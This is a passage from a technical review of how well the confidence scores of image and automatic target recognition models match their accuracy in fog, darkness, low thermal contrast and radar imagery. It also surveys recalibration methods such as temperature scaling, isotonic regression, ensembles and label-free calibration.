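*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports tests of 14 classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. Noise caused the worst overconfidence, with mean confidence 0.38 higher than accuracy over four types of noise. Kalita and Singh then blurred the noisy images slightly and measured how much each prediction changed. The size of the change identified wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the gap between the two highest logits. Blurring removes some of the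 noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably came from the noise and not from the object.

For artificial weather, these checks on whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly were no better than the logit gap. The finding is therefore more relevant to noisy images, such as those taken at night, than to fog.

### A worked example with fog and automatic gain

A model with one feature and two classes is enough to show how fog can cause overconfidence. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real sensor. Let the feature x have a mean of +m for tanks and −m for trucks, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s around each mean. If the two classes are equally common, the log-odds of a tank (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of a truck) are

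$$\log\frac{P(\text{tank}\mid x)}{P(\text{truck}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2mx}{s^2}$$

A model that has learned this formula perfectly in clear air outputs "tank" when x is positive and "truck" when it is negative. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|2mx/s²|)). With m = 2 and s = 1, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 97.7%, and it is calibrated at every score.

Fog now multiplies both means by t, a number between 0 and 1, while the noise from the sensor stays the same. Substituting tm for m gives the true log-odds:

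$$\frac{2tmx}{s^2}$$

The model still uses 2mx/s², which is too large by a factor of 1/t, or 2.5 when t = 0.4. The means are now 0.8 standard deviations from the dividing line, so accuracy falls to 78.8%. Mean confidence also falls, because x is closer to zero on average, but only to 90.3%.

Many cameras respond to a flat, grey image by increasing the gain. Suppose the camera divides x by t. This puts the means back at +m and −m but increases the noise to s/t. For the amplified feature x′, the true log-odds are

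$$\frac{2mx'}{(s/t)^2} = \frac{2t^2mx'}{s^2}$$

The model uses 2mx′/s², so its log-odds are now too large by a factor of 1/t², or 6.25. Amplification does not change the sign of x, so every answer stays the same. Accuracy remains 78.8%, but mean confidence rises to 96.0%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Chance that a prediction scored 0.9 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 98% | 98% | 90% |
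| Fog | 79% | 90% | 71% |
| Fog with automatic gain | 79% | 96% | 59% |

Gain makes the image look better without adding information about the vehicle, yet it nearly restores the confidence the model had in clear air. Thermal cameras may be especially prone to this problem because their signal is often weak compared with their noise, as *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) explains.

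The error-detection AUROC is the same before and after gain because the scores stay in the same order. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 in fog, or by 6.25 after gain, would recalibrate this model. The right divisor depends on the density of the fog, so temperature scaling, which uses a single divisor, cannot calibrate the model in every condition.

### What the example leaves out

Fog also scatters light into the camera. This backscatter brightens the whole image, which in the example would shift x in the same direction for both classes. If it added 1 to x in the fog case before gain, the model would mistake 58% of trucks for tanks, up from 21%, but only 4% of tanks for trucks. A model can therefore become biased towards one class as well as overconfident.

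Scattering also blurs fine detail, which a single feature cannot represent. Blur might erase the outline of a gun barrel but leave the hull visible, so a network with many features loses some of its evidence and keeps the rest. The resulting error would vary between pairs of classes instead of following a single factor such as 1/t.

The example has no missed objects either, because the model gives an answer for every vehicle. Taylor and colleagues cite a test of a version of Faster R-CNN on a different collection of driving scenes, with thresholds chosen on familiar images. Most of the model's errors were missed objects.

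The mix of targets can also change. The formula assumes that tanks and trucks are equally common. If only one vehicle in ten is a tank, the true log-odds are lower by log 9 (about 2.2). A tank report scored 0.9 would then be right half the time in clear air and 21% of the time in the example's fog.

Kalita and Singh measured a similar effect in retinal scans. They trained models on scans of which 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and tested them on a set in which all four diagnoses were equally common. The models recognised 14% of the drusen cases. Correcting the logits for the new mix of diagnoses raised this to 53%, but the correction requires knowing or estimating how common each class is, which may be difficult on a battlefield.

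### Why confidence can also fall too far

A small change to the example makes the model underconfident instead of overconfident. Suppose the spread around each mean comes from differences between vehicles, such as their paint or the angle of view, and the sensor adds almost no noise. Fog then shrinks the spread along with the means. Tanks and trucks remain as easy to separate as before, so accuracy stays at 98%, but the model's log-odds shrink to 40% of what they were and its mean confidence drops to 92%. In this case, automatic gain would restore calibration completely. Whether gain helps or harms depends on how much of the variation comes from the scene and how much from the sensor.

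*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) also gives evidence of a more general reason why networks become less confident on unfamiliar images. The study used eight datasets, including artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards the best constant prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a score equal to its share of the training images.

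Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers. Unfamiliar images match the patterns in a network's weights less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the constants the network adds at each layer dominate the output. The theorem about ReLU networks does not contradict this, because it concerns inputs whose values grow without limit. An unfamiliar image within the normal brightness range can produce a weaker signal. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this tendency, including images deliberately altered to fool a network.

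If an image contained no information, the correct score for each class would be that class's share of the training data, provided the mix of targets had not changed. A model becomes underconfident if its scores approach those shares while the image is still readable. Kang and colleagues measured how close the outputs came to the constant, not their calibration, so their results do not show how often this happens. In a detector trained mostly on empty background, the same drift would probably push the scores of faint objects below the operating threshold, causing more misses.

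Some models are underconfident on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. In both groups, damage generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older models were already overconfident and became more so. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the damage partly cancelled that error and their ECE fell. One of them, ConvNeXt, stayed underconfident even under severe damage.

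A falling ECE in bad weather can therefore mean that two errors are cancelling each other out. This might also partly explain the slightly lower ECE of the YOLO detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, but the published figures do not show whether their scores were too low in clear weather.

A network's design does not determine whether its confidence scores will be too high or too low, so an operator cannot tell which to expect just from knowing that a recognition system uses ConvNeXt. Su and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 25 broad categories. It was overconfident on clean images, with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 91%. The ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested chose among 1,000 classes and was underconfident. The two models differed in training as well as task. Newer models like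 those in the second study usually learn from very large image collections first, with techniques that discourage extreme scores.

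## What is known about infrared, radar and fielded military systems?

Very little public evidence shows whether confidence scores match accuracy on military sensors. Researchers have proposed definitions for these scores, and a few have measured confidence on infrared images of people or radar images of vehicles, but they rarely break down the results by weather or time of day. Public figures for systems in military use cover accuracy but not calibration.

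### Sandia's definition of confidence

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, has published on this problem for at least two decades. Its 2003 paper *An informative confidence metric for ATR* concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image. The paper argues that an image analyst needs a reliability estimate with every declaration, and shows that recognisers that seem alike can differ fundamentally in whether they can identify targets with high confidence. Calibration does not remove this difference, because a calibrated recogniser can still give right and wrong declarations the same score.

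Twenty years later, Richards, in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, still called the subject "understudied, underdeveloped, and often-neglected". Richards blames the difficulty of the calculation and a lack of careful thought about what confidence should represent. A useful recogniser has to assess how certain its declared identity is compared with the alternatives. In the proposed method, engineers characterise the recogniser in advance, and the system then makes a simple calculation each time it runs, using information that almost all recognisers already provide.

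Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of how such a method can work, though it may differ from Richards's own equations:

$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Here H_i is the hypothesis that the object is of type i, and D is the recogniser's output. The advance tests supply P(D | H_i), how often targets of type i produce that output. P(H_i) is how common type i is. The table uses invented test results and assumes that tanks and trucks are equally common.

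| Condition | Tanks reported as "tank" | Trucks reported as "tank" | Chance that a "tank" report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Fog | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 64% |

If the engineers tested only in clear air, the system will report 0.90 in fog as well. To report 0.64, it needs test results from fog and a way to detect fog. Like softmax, the formula assigns probability only to the types on its list, even if the vehicle is none of them.

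### Infrared images of military vehicles

Characterising a recogniser in every condition takes far more data than is publicly available. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army image database as the largest and most comprehensive public set of thermal images of ground-based military platforms. A mid-wave infrared camera filmed each vehicle for a minute as it drove in a circle, by day and by night, at nine distances from 1 to 5 km.

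With 72 viewing angles, this gives 1,296 combinations for each vehicle, with about 25 frames per combination. An accuracy of 90% measured on 25 independent images has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and the error would be larger here because successive video frames are far from independent. All the footage comes from a desert, so it cannot be used to measure how a recogniser performs in snow.

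Safdar and colleagues used the database to test detection at an unfamiliar distance. They trained a modified YOLO detector on day and night images of four vehicles at 1 to 2.5 km. Its mAP50 was 0.996 on other frames from the same distances, but fell to 0.377 at 3 km. At that distance, the T-72 tank scored highest, at 0.62, and the pickup truck lowest, at 0.16. They suggest that the smaller targets, the loss of image structure and the different background clutter all contributed to the drop.

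Precision fell from 0.996 to 0.512, so the average confidence score of a calibrated detector's reported detections would have to fall from about 1 to about 0.5. The study measured precision, recall and mAP, so it does not show whether the scores fell. The 0.996 is probably too high, because the training and test frames at the distances where it was measured came from the same short videos.

### Low thermal contrast

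Thermal cameras work in the dark, but they need a temperature difference between the target and its surroundings. Gallagher and Oughton (2022), in *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods*, describe thermal crossover, which occurs when the target and the ground reach the same temperature and the contrast between them disappears. It typically happens twice a day, depending on the season and the environment. It is a greater problem for a drone camera pointed down than for a camera at ground level, where the target is often set against a dark horizon.

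Their own best detector, which used blended visible and longwave infrared images, reached an mAP of 98.4% on people, cars and trucks. They also collected images at night but left them out of training and testing, so that figure does not measure how well the detector works in the dark.

No calibration study in infrared has sorted its images by weather or by time of crossover, as far as the published work shows. *Correctness Metric Matters* comes closest, because it sorts them by contrast. It trained a small YOLO detector to find people in HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 infrared drone images taken from 60 to 130 m up, by day and by night. The measure of contrast is the signal-to-clutter ratio:

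$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{|\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{background}}|}{\sigma_{\text{background}}}$$

The ratio is the difference in average brightness between the person and the nearby ground, divided by the standard deviation of the ground's brightness. At crossover it would be near zero. The researchers divided the images into three equal groups by this ratio, then did the same with FLIR ADAS, a set of thermal street scenes in which people appear larger.

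| Images | Error averaged over | Low contrast | Middle | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-UAV (drone) | Images | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| HIT-UAV (drone) | Detections | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| FLIR ADAS (street) | Images | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| FLIR ADAS (street) | Detections | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

Low-contrast images have the largest calibration error in the drone set and the smallest in the street scenes when each image counts equally, but both rankings reverse when each detection counts equally. One reason is the large number of low-scoring false detections, which probably also made the YOLO models' calibration look better than it was on the road. In the high-contrast street scenes, the detector produced 35,351 false detections and 6,695 correct ones. These results neither confirm nor refute the expectation that calibration gets worse as thermal contrast falls.

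The image-averaged error also differs from the usual calibration error because it takes the gap between score and correctness for each detection separately, without sorting detections into bands. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore get an error above zero. If detections scored 0.7 are completely right 70% of the time and completely wrong otherwise, the average gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Like the Brier score, this measure mixes calibration with discrimination.

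A separate experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence that image contrast affects a thermal detector's confidence. The researchers cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them into high-contrast ones. After allowing for the effect of pasting itself, the detector's confidence rose by 0.15 on average over 44 cases. Moving people from high-contrast images to low-contrast ones lowered it by 0.11 over 36 cases.

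The pixels showing the people had not changed, so the detector was responding to their surroundings. The score for an unchanged target could therefore shift during the day as the ground warms and cools. Some of that shift would be justified, since surroundings affect how easily a person can be mistaken for something else, but the experiment did not test how closely confidence followed accuracy.

### What counts as right when the target is a few pixels wide

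In HIT-UAV, a person covers 0.09% of the image on average, and the smallest fill a box of about 4 by 12 pixels. For a box that small, a prediction that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically has an IoU of only 0.30, which is below the usual threshold for a correct detection.

*Correctness Metric Matters* proposes a different measure, the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is really a similarity between 0 and 1. For two boxes of the same size it is

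$$\mathrm{NWD} = e^{-d/C}$$

where d is the distance between their centres and C is 15.6 pixels for this dataset. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to cause confusion, 83.8% had a value above 0.5 on this measure. Their centres were typically 4.5 pixels off, compared with a diagonal of about 22 pixels for the person, so most of them were plainly on or near the right target. A detector that scores them highly looks overconfident under the IoU rule and reasonable under the other.

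The alternative rule is lenient, however. Two boxes of equal size pass it if their centres are within 10.8 pixels, and the typical person in these images is 12 pixels wide. A box could lie entirely to one side of a four-pixel-wide person and still count as correct. This may be acceptable when a rescue team only needs to know where to look, but not when a system has to show which of two neighbouring figures it has identified.

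The researchers also scored an ordinarily trained detector under a third rule, which requires the centres to be within 3 pixels of each other. The errors are again averaged over images, and they come from a shorter training run than the one above.

| Rule for a right detection | Low contrast | Middle | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
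| Centres within 3 pixels | 0.105 | 0.123 | 0.132 |

The differences in the top two rows are no larger than the variation between training runs. Under the 3-pixel rule, high contrast clearly has the largest error.

The rule also affects training. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the detector's scores towards the IoU, the error in low contrast rose from 0.069 to 0.076. Pushing the scores towards the more generous measure instead gave an error of 0.071, still slightly worse than with no penalty.

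### Giving the detector real temperatures

Thermal cameras can record a calibrated temperature for each pixel, but most recognition software receives only a grey image derived from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, tested how also giving a detector the temperatures affects its confidence. They used a standard ECE with 15 bands and counted a detection as correct at an IoU of 0.5. Two of them also wrote the drone study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

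Their detector looked for people in FLIR ADAS street scenes. It first proposed boxes, then used the temperature difference between each box and its surroundings to adjust how much evidence it assigned to "person" and "background". They also trained other versions with altered temperature differences, ten times each.

| What the detector received | Mean ECE | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| True temperature differences | 0.142 | 0.485 |
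| Differences with the absolute scale removed | 0.050 | 0.483 |
| Differences shuffled among the target pixels | 0.053 | 0.480 |
| Contrast from the grey image | 0.151 | 0.463 |
| Random values | 0.037 | 0.519 |

The ECE with true temperatures was nearly three times that of the versions that lost either the absolute scale or the match between each value and its position in the image, though accuracy barely differed among the three. One of the ten runs with true temperatures had an ECE of 0.457, which raises the mean, but the other nine still average about 0.106.

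The random values produced the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy, but the ECE was low mainly because nine in ten scores were below about 0.06 and most candidate boxes contained only background. The version without the absolute scale is better evidence, since its ECE was still low with about a tenth of its scores above 0.65.

A more informative sensor signal therefore does not guarantee more trustworthy confidence. A detector that learns absolute temperature differences in one season might stay just as confident in another season, when the same differences indicate something else. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which a detector trained in one range of ambient temperatures lost accuracy in others, and training on mixed temperatures restored it.

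### Radar changes for different reasons

SAR supplies its own illumination and works in nearly all weather, so fog and darkness affect it much less than they affect a camera, but its images vary for other reasons. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in a target's pose and in its moving parts, such as a tank with its turret turned. A radar with a different frequency band or resolution produces different images of the same vehicle. Speckle (the grainy noise typical of radar images), objects that hide one another, and deliberate jamming also affect the images. A recogniser that passed tests in every weather condition could still encounter any of these for the first time in use.

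Most published work relies on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Lee and Kim (2024) write in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* that modern networks recognise its targets almost perfectly, but that this success does not carry over to real use. MSTAR's images are carefully prepared, while real datasets are too small, poor in quality and incomplete. A real scene will also contain vehicles and clutter that the network never saw in training.

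Near-perfect accuracy also makes confidence scores hard to check. If a network is right on 99% of 2,000 test images, it makes only 20 errors, so there are few wrong answers whose scores can be compared with those of right ones.

Lee and Kim tested whether the highest softmax score could be used to detect vehicle types that a network had not been trained on. They trained a network on five of MSTAR's ten vehicle types, then tested it on 3,502 images of all ten. When the known types were a self-propelled howitzer and four lighter armoured vehicles, a threshold on the score separated them fairly well from the unknown types, which were two tanks, a truck, a bulldozer and an anti-aircraft gun. When they swapped the two groups, the boundary between known and unknown types was much less distinct.

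The best threshold was nearly the same in both tests, so nobody could have told from its value that it had stopped working. Lee and Kim also chose each threshold using all the test images, including those of the unknown vehicles. A fielded system could not do this, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar vehicles it will meet. In practice, the problem with Bayes' rule is that a score that only compares known types may detect an unlisted type in one test and miss it in another.

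Their proposed remedy subtracts the network's internal description of one image from that of another, so that clutter common to both cancels out and the differences between vehicles stand out more. Random sensor noise does not cancel, and the method depends on the images having similar backgrounds.

A network can also estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images* (Blomerus, 2022) compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. On out-of-distribution data, the ordinary network was overconfident, while the Bayesian one reported low confidence. Blomerus also used this uncertainty to mark regions of a radar scene where the detector's confidence was high or low, which would show an analyst where to look again.

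The Bayesian network gave better warnings but was less accurate on familiar images. It was right on 93.1% of them, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary network. That is more than twice as many errors, 69 per thousand images instead of 32, though Blomerus calls the difference marginal. Whether the better warnings justify the extra errors depends on how often unfamiliar targets appear and whether someone acts on the warnings.

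### Project Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for a fielded system are for Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for finding objects in drone footage and other imagery. Bloomberg reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

Maven's training data reportedly came largely from deserts, and the software performed poorly in snow in Ukraine in 2022. The same kind of distribution shift makes road detectors less accurate. The Army's thermal database was also filmed in a desert, so training on it would not have prepared a system for snow either. A single accuracy figure does not show such differences between conditions, and neither does an ECE computed over mixed weather.

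These figures come from press reports, not published test results. A fair comparison between people and software would require the same images, the same list of targets and the same rule for a correct answer, and a percentage alone does not show whether the test met those conditions.

An accuracy of 60% does not show whether Maven's confidence scores were well calibrated. The scores were badly overconfident if they averaged 0.9, but may have been well calibrated if they averaged 0.6. Checking this would require the score and outcome of each identification, sorted by terrain and weather. No such data appear to be public for Maven or any other fielded target recognition system.

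## Can confidence be corrected for conditions the model has not seen?

Confidence can be only partly corrected for conditions the model has not seen. With labelled images from the conditions in which a model will work, engineers can usually correct its confidence scores without retraining it. Correcting the scores for fog or darkness from clear-weather images is much less reliable, and each method relies on an assumption about how the new images differ from the old ones. The evidence in this section comes from road scenes, everyday photographs and drawings, not from military sensors.

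### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores to match its accuracy without changing its predictions. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier, a temperature of 2 lowers the tank score from 0.84 to 0.63 and raises the other two to 0.23 and 0.14. The classes stay in the same order, so the model still predicts "tank" and its accuracy doesn't change. To choose the temperature, engineers run the trained model on labelled images held out from training and pick the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss.

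Temperature scaling has a weakness in detectors that score each class separately. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. If detections scored 0.5 are right only 30% of the time, no temperature can correct them. Platt scaling solves this by adding a shift b to the rescaled logit:

$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

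With b = −0.85, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.30.

Isotonic regression finds the corrected scores that best fit the held-out outcomes without assuming a formula of this kind. The only condition is that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose equal numbers of held-out detections score about 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the shares that are correct are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The two middle shares are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.45. Later detections that score 0.9 get a corrected score of 0.8. Isotonic regression needs more held-out data than fitting a single temperature does, and the ties created by merging scores can slightly change the error-detection AUROC.

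### Corrections fitted in clear weather and used in fog

In the earlier example with two vehicle classes, the right temperature was 1 in clear air but 2.5 in fog, so a temperature fitted in clear air would leave the fog scores unchanged. Using 2.5 in both conditions would fix the fog scores but make the model underconfident in clear air, where its mean confidence would be 92% and its accuracy 98%. The outcome was worse in Ferdous's food experiment, where a temperature below 1, fitted on clean photographs, increased overconfidence in severe low light.

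Real detectors do not always behave like the example. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues fitted corrections on ordinary images and tested them on altered or unfamiliar ones. Their main detector was Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR. They fitted a separate correction for each class, after removing low-scoring boxes that would have dominated the fit.

Their calibration error works like ECE, but it compares the average score in each band with the average IoU instead of accuracy, and averages the results over classes. A detection that matches no object counts as an IoU of zero. They measured detection errors separately, with

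$$\mathrm{LRP} = \frac{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + \sum_i E_i}{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + N_{TP}}$$

where the three N terms count false alarms, misses and correct detections, and E_i is the position error of correct detection i, between 0 and 1. The table gives both measures as percentages, with and without isotonic regression. Lower is better.

| Test images | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected | LRP, uncorrected | LRP, corrected |
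|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 20.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Cityscapes, other artificial damage | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 12.7 | 7.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| COCO, artificial damage | 14.6 | 10.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Obj45K (photographs from another source) | 16.4 | 17.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

The correction fitted on clear street scenes worked nearly as well in fog. Detection was still much worse in fog than in clear scenes, and recalibration did not improve it. LRP combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so these figures do not show which of them fog made worse. An operator would have had more accurate scores for the reported vehicles, but would have been no more likely to learn of the ones the detector missed.

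The correction probably carried over because this fog barely changed the relation between score and box quality. The uncorrected error was slightly lower in fog than in clear scenes, possibly because the vehicles most affected by fog scored below the operating threshold and became misses, which the calibration error excludes. The fog was also computer-generated, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that accuracy in artificial fog was a poor predictor of accuracy in real fog.

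The correction worked less well on other kinds of damage and was slightly harmful on Obj45K. A separate test shows how much the choice of fitting images matters. Kuzucu and colleagues measured an ordinary detection ECE of 12.8% for a detector trained on COCO. Isotonic regression fitted on held-out COCO images cut this to 1.3%, but the same method fitted on a different photograph collection raised it to 14.2%. Recalibrating an infrared recogniser on desert footage before sending it to a snowy region could likewise increase its calibration error.

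Building calibration into training did not solve the problem either. Three detectors trained to produce better-calibrated scores had errors of 20.0% to 24.7% on Foggy Cityscapes, compared with 18.5% for the ordinary detector.

### Ensembles, dropout and evidential learning

Some methods change how the model produces its scores instead of correcting them afterwards. To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, run all of them on each new image, and average their scores:

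$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

M is the number of networks. The networks tend to agree on images like the training data but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average score. If one network scores a vehicle 0.9 for tank and 0.1 for truck, and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each.

Two networks that both score the vehicle 0.5 produce the same average, though they agree that the image is ambiguous. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of scores is, distinguishes the two cases:

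$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The average scores have an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The conflicting networks have an entropy of 0.47 bits each, so their disagreement, measured as the difference, is 0.53 bits. The disagreement is zero for the two networks that both score 0.5. Researchers often use this measure to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The estimate fails if every network makes the same mistake, which can easily happen when they have all learned from the same clear-weather images.

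Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. It is usually turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so repeated runs on the same image give different scores. The system averages these scores as an ensemble would. It stores only one network, but the versions that dropout produces vary less than separately trained networks.

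Both methods require a lot of computation for a sensor platform. Taylor and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame for the large YOLOv8x detector on a laptop graphics processor. At that speed, five similar networks run one after another would take about 0.8 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 11 metres. More processors would reduce the delay but add weight, heat and power consumption. Dropout can take less time if the random switching is limited to the last layers, because the earlier layers then run only once.

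Ensembles did best under heavy damage in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, but those tests used classifiers. A detector also has to work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations with 3D object detectors on nuScenes, a collection of urban driving scenes. On ordinary scenes, a camera detector's detection ECE rose from 8.6% to 9.1% with six-network ensembles and 9.5% with six-pass dropout, while mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2% and 36.9%, respectively.

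Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the poor results to the merging step, which treated neighbouring traffic cones and barriers as one object. Vehicles parked close together could cause the same problem in target recognition.

Evidential learning needs only one network and one run. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes, which the system turns into scores and a separate measure of uncertainty u:

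$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1)$$

Suppose the evidence for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier is 20, 3 and 1. Then S is 27, the tank score is 0.78 and the uncertainty is 0.11. If the evidence is 2, 0 and 0, the tank score is 0.60 and the uncertainty is also 0.60. With no evidence, each class scores one third and the uncertainty is 1. Unlike softmax, this output preserves the total amount of evidence behind the answer.

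Training an evidential network rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the wrong ones. If the training set has no foggy images, the network doesn't learn to assign them little evidence, and noise that resembles a truck can still produce strong evidence for "truck". Evidential networks take little compute to run, but their reliability in bad weather is largely unproven. Neither Ovadia and colleagues nor Beemelmanns and colleagues included one in their comparisons. The infrared detector that Zhang and colleagues tested also assigned evidence to its classes, and its calibration depended heavily on the temperature signal it received.

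### Adjusting the correction to unfamiliar objects

A fixed temperature applies the same correction to every detection. Beemelmanns and colleagues vary the correction according to how closely each detected object resembles those in the training data. Their detectors represent each possible object as a list of 256 numbers, called a query. After training, they collected the queries that had matched real objects and fitted a statistical model of how common different values were. This model gives each new query a density, which is higher the more common similar queries were in training.

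The system then converts the density into d, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the calibration images, and uses it to adjust the temperature:

$$T(d) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d)\bigr)$$

The constant s controls how strongly density affects the temperature, and γ limits the size of the adjustment. With invented values of T = 1.5, γ = 0.3 and s = −1, an object two standard deviations below the average density gets a temperature of 1.93. Because γ must stay below 1 to guarantee a positive temperature, the adjustment can never double the temperature, but the earlier fog example required a factor of 2.5. The researchers also combined density with isotonic regression, which does not have this limit.

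They fitted everything on ordinary scenes, then tested it on copies with ten kinds of artificial damage, each at three strengths. They used the camera detector and one based on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The table gives the detection ECE in per cent, averaged over all types and strengths of damage, and lower values are better.

| Correction | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
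| None | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Temperature, one for all classes | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| Temperature, one per class | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Temperature per class, with density | 9.7 | 13.0 |
| Isotonic regression, one for all classes | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, one per class | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression per class, with density | 7.2 | 6.9 |

Adding density slightly improved each method that used a separate correction for each class. Fitting a separate isotonic correction for each class cut the camera detector's error by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for adding density. When the calibration measure also took box position into account, adding density lowered the best method's error by about two points for both detectors.

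It helped more when the detector was tested in a different city. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston, then tested it in Singapore. Isotonic regression cut its detection ECE from 10.1% to 5.1%, and adding density cut it to 3.6%.

The method assumes that unfamiliar queries are the most likely to produce wrong answers, and that this link is the same in bad weather as among the calibration images. Fog could break the link by removing so much detail that a truck's query resembles an ordinary tank's. The density would then be high even though the answer was wrong. The averages combine all kinds of damage, so they do not show how well the method works in fog.

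The extra computing time is small. The more accurate density model took 9 milliseconds to process 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor, and a simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds and gave almost the same calibration. An aircraft's onboard computer would probably be slower, but either model should take much less time than running the whole detector six times.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

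Labelled images of a foggy battlefield are hard to get in time, but the sensor can quickly supply unlabelled ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) uses unlabelled images to choose a calibration temperature. This is possible because calibration requires only the share of right answers in each score band, not knowledge of which individual answers are right.

The system sorts labelled images from the old conditions into bands of equal size by score and finds the accuracy in each band. It does the same sorting for the unlabelled images, and estimates their overall accuracy by one of the methods described below. Then it scales every band by the same ratio:

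$$\tilde{A}_{\text{new},m} = A_{\text{old},m} \cdot \frac{\tilde{A}_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}}$$

A is accuracy, m is the band, and the tilde marks an estimate. If accuracy is 90% in clear weather and an estimated 70% in fog, a band that was 98% accurate in clear weather has an estimated accuracy of 76% in fog. Finally, the system tries a range of temperatures and keeps the one that brings the average scores closest to these estimates.

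Penso tested the method on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. The networks learned from labelled images in one style and adapted to another using unlabelled images. With one adaptation method, the average calibration error was 31.3% without correction and 16.7% with a temperature fitted on the original style. The label-free method reduced the error to 7.9%. A temperature fitted with the true labels, which would be unavailable in practice, reduced it to 5.2%.

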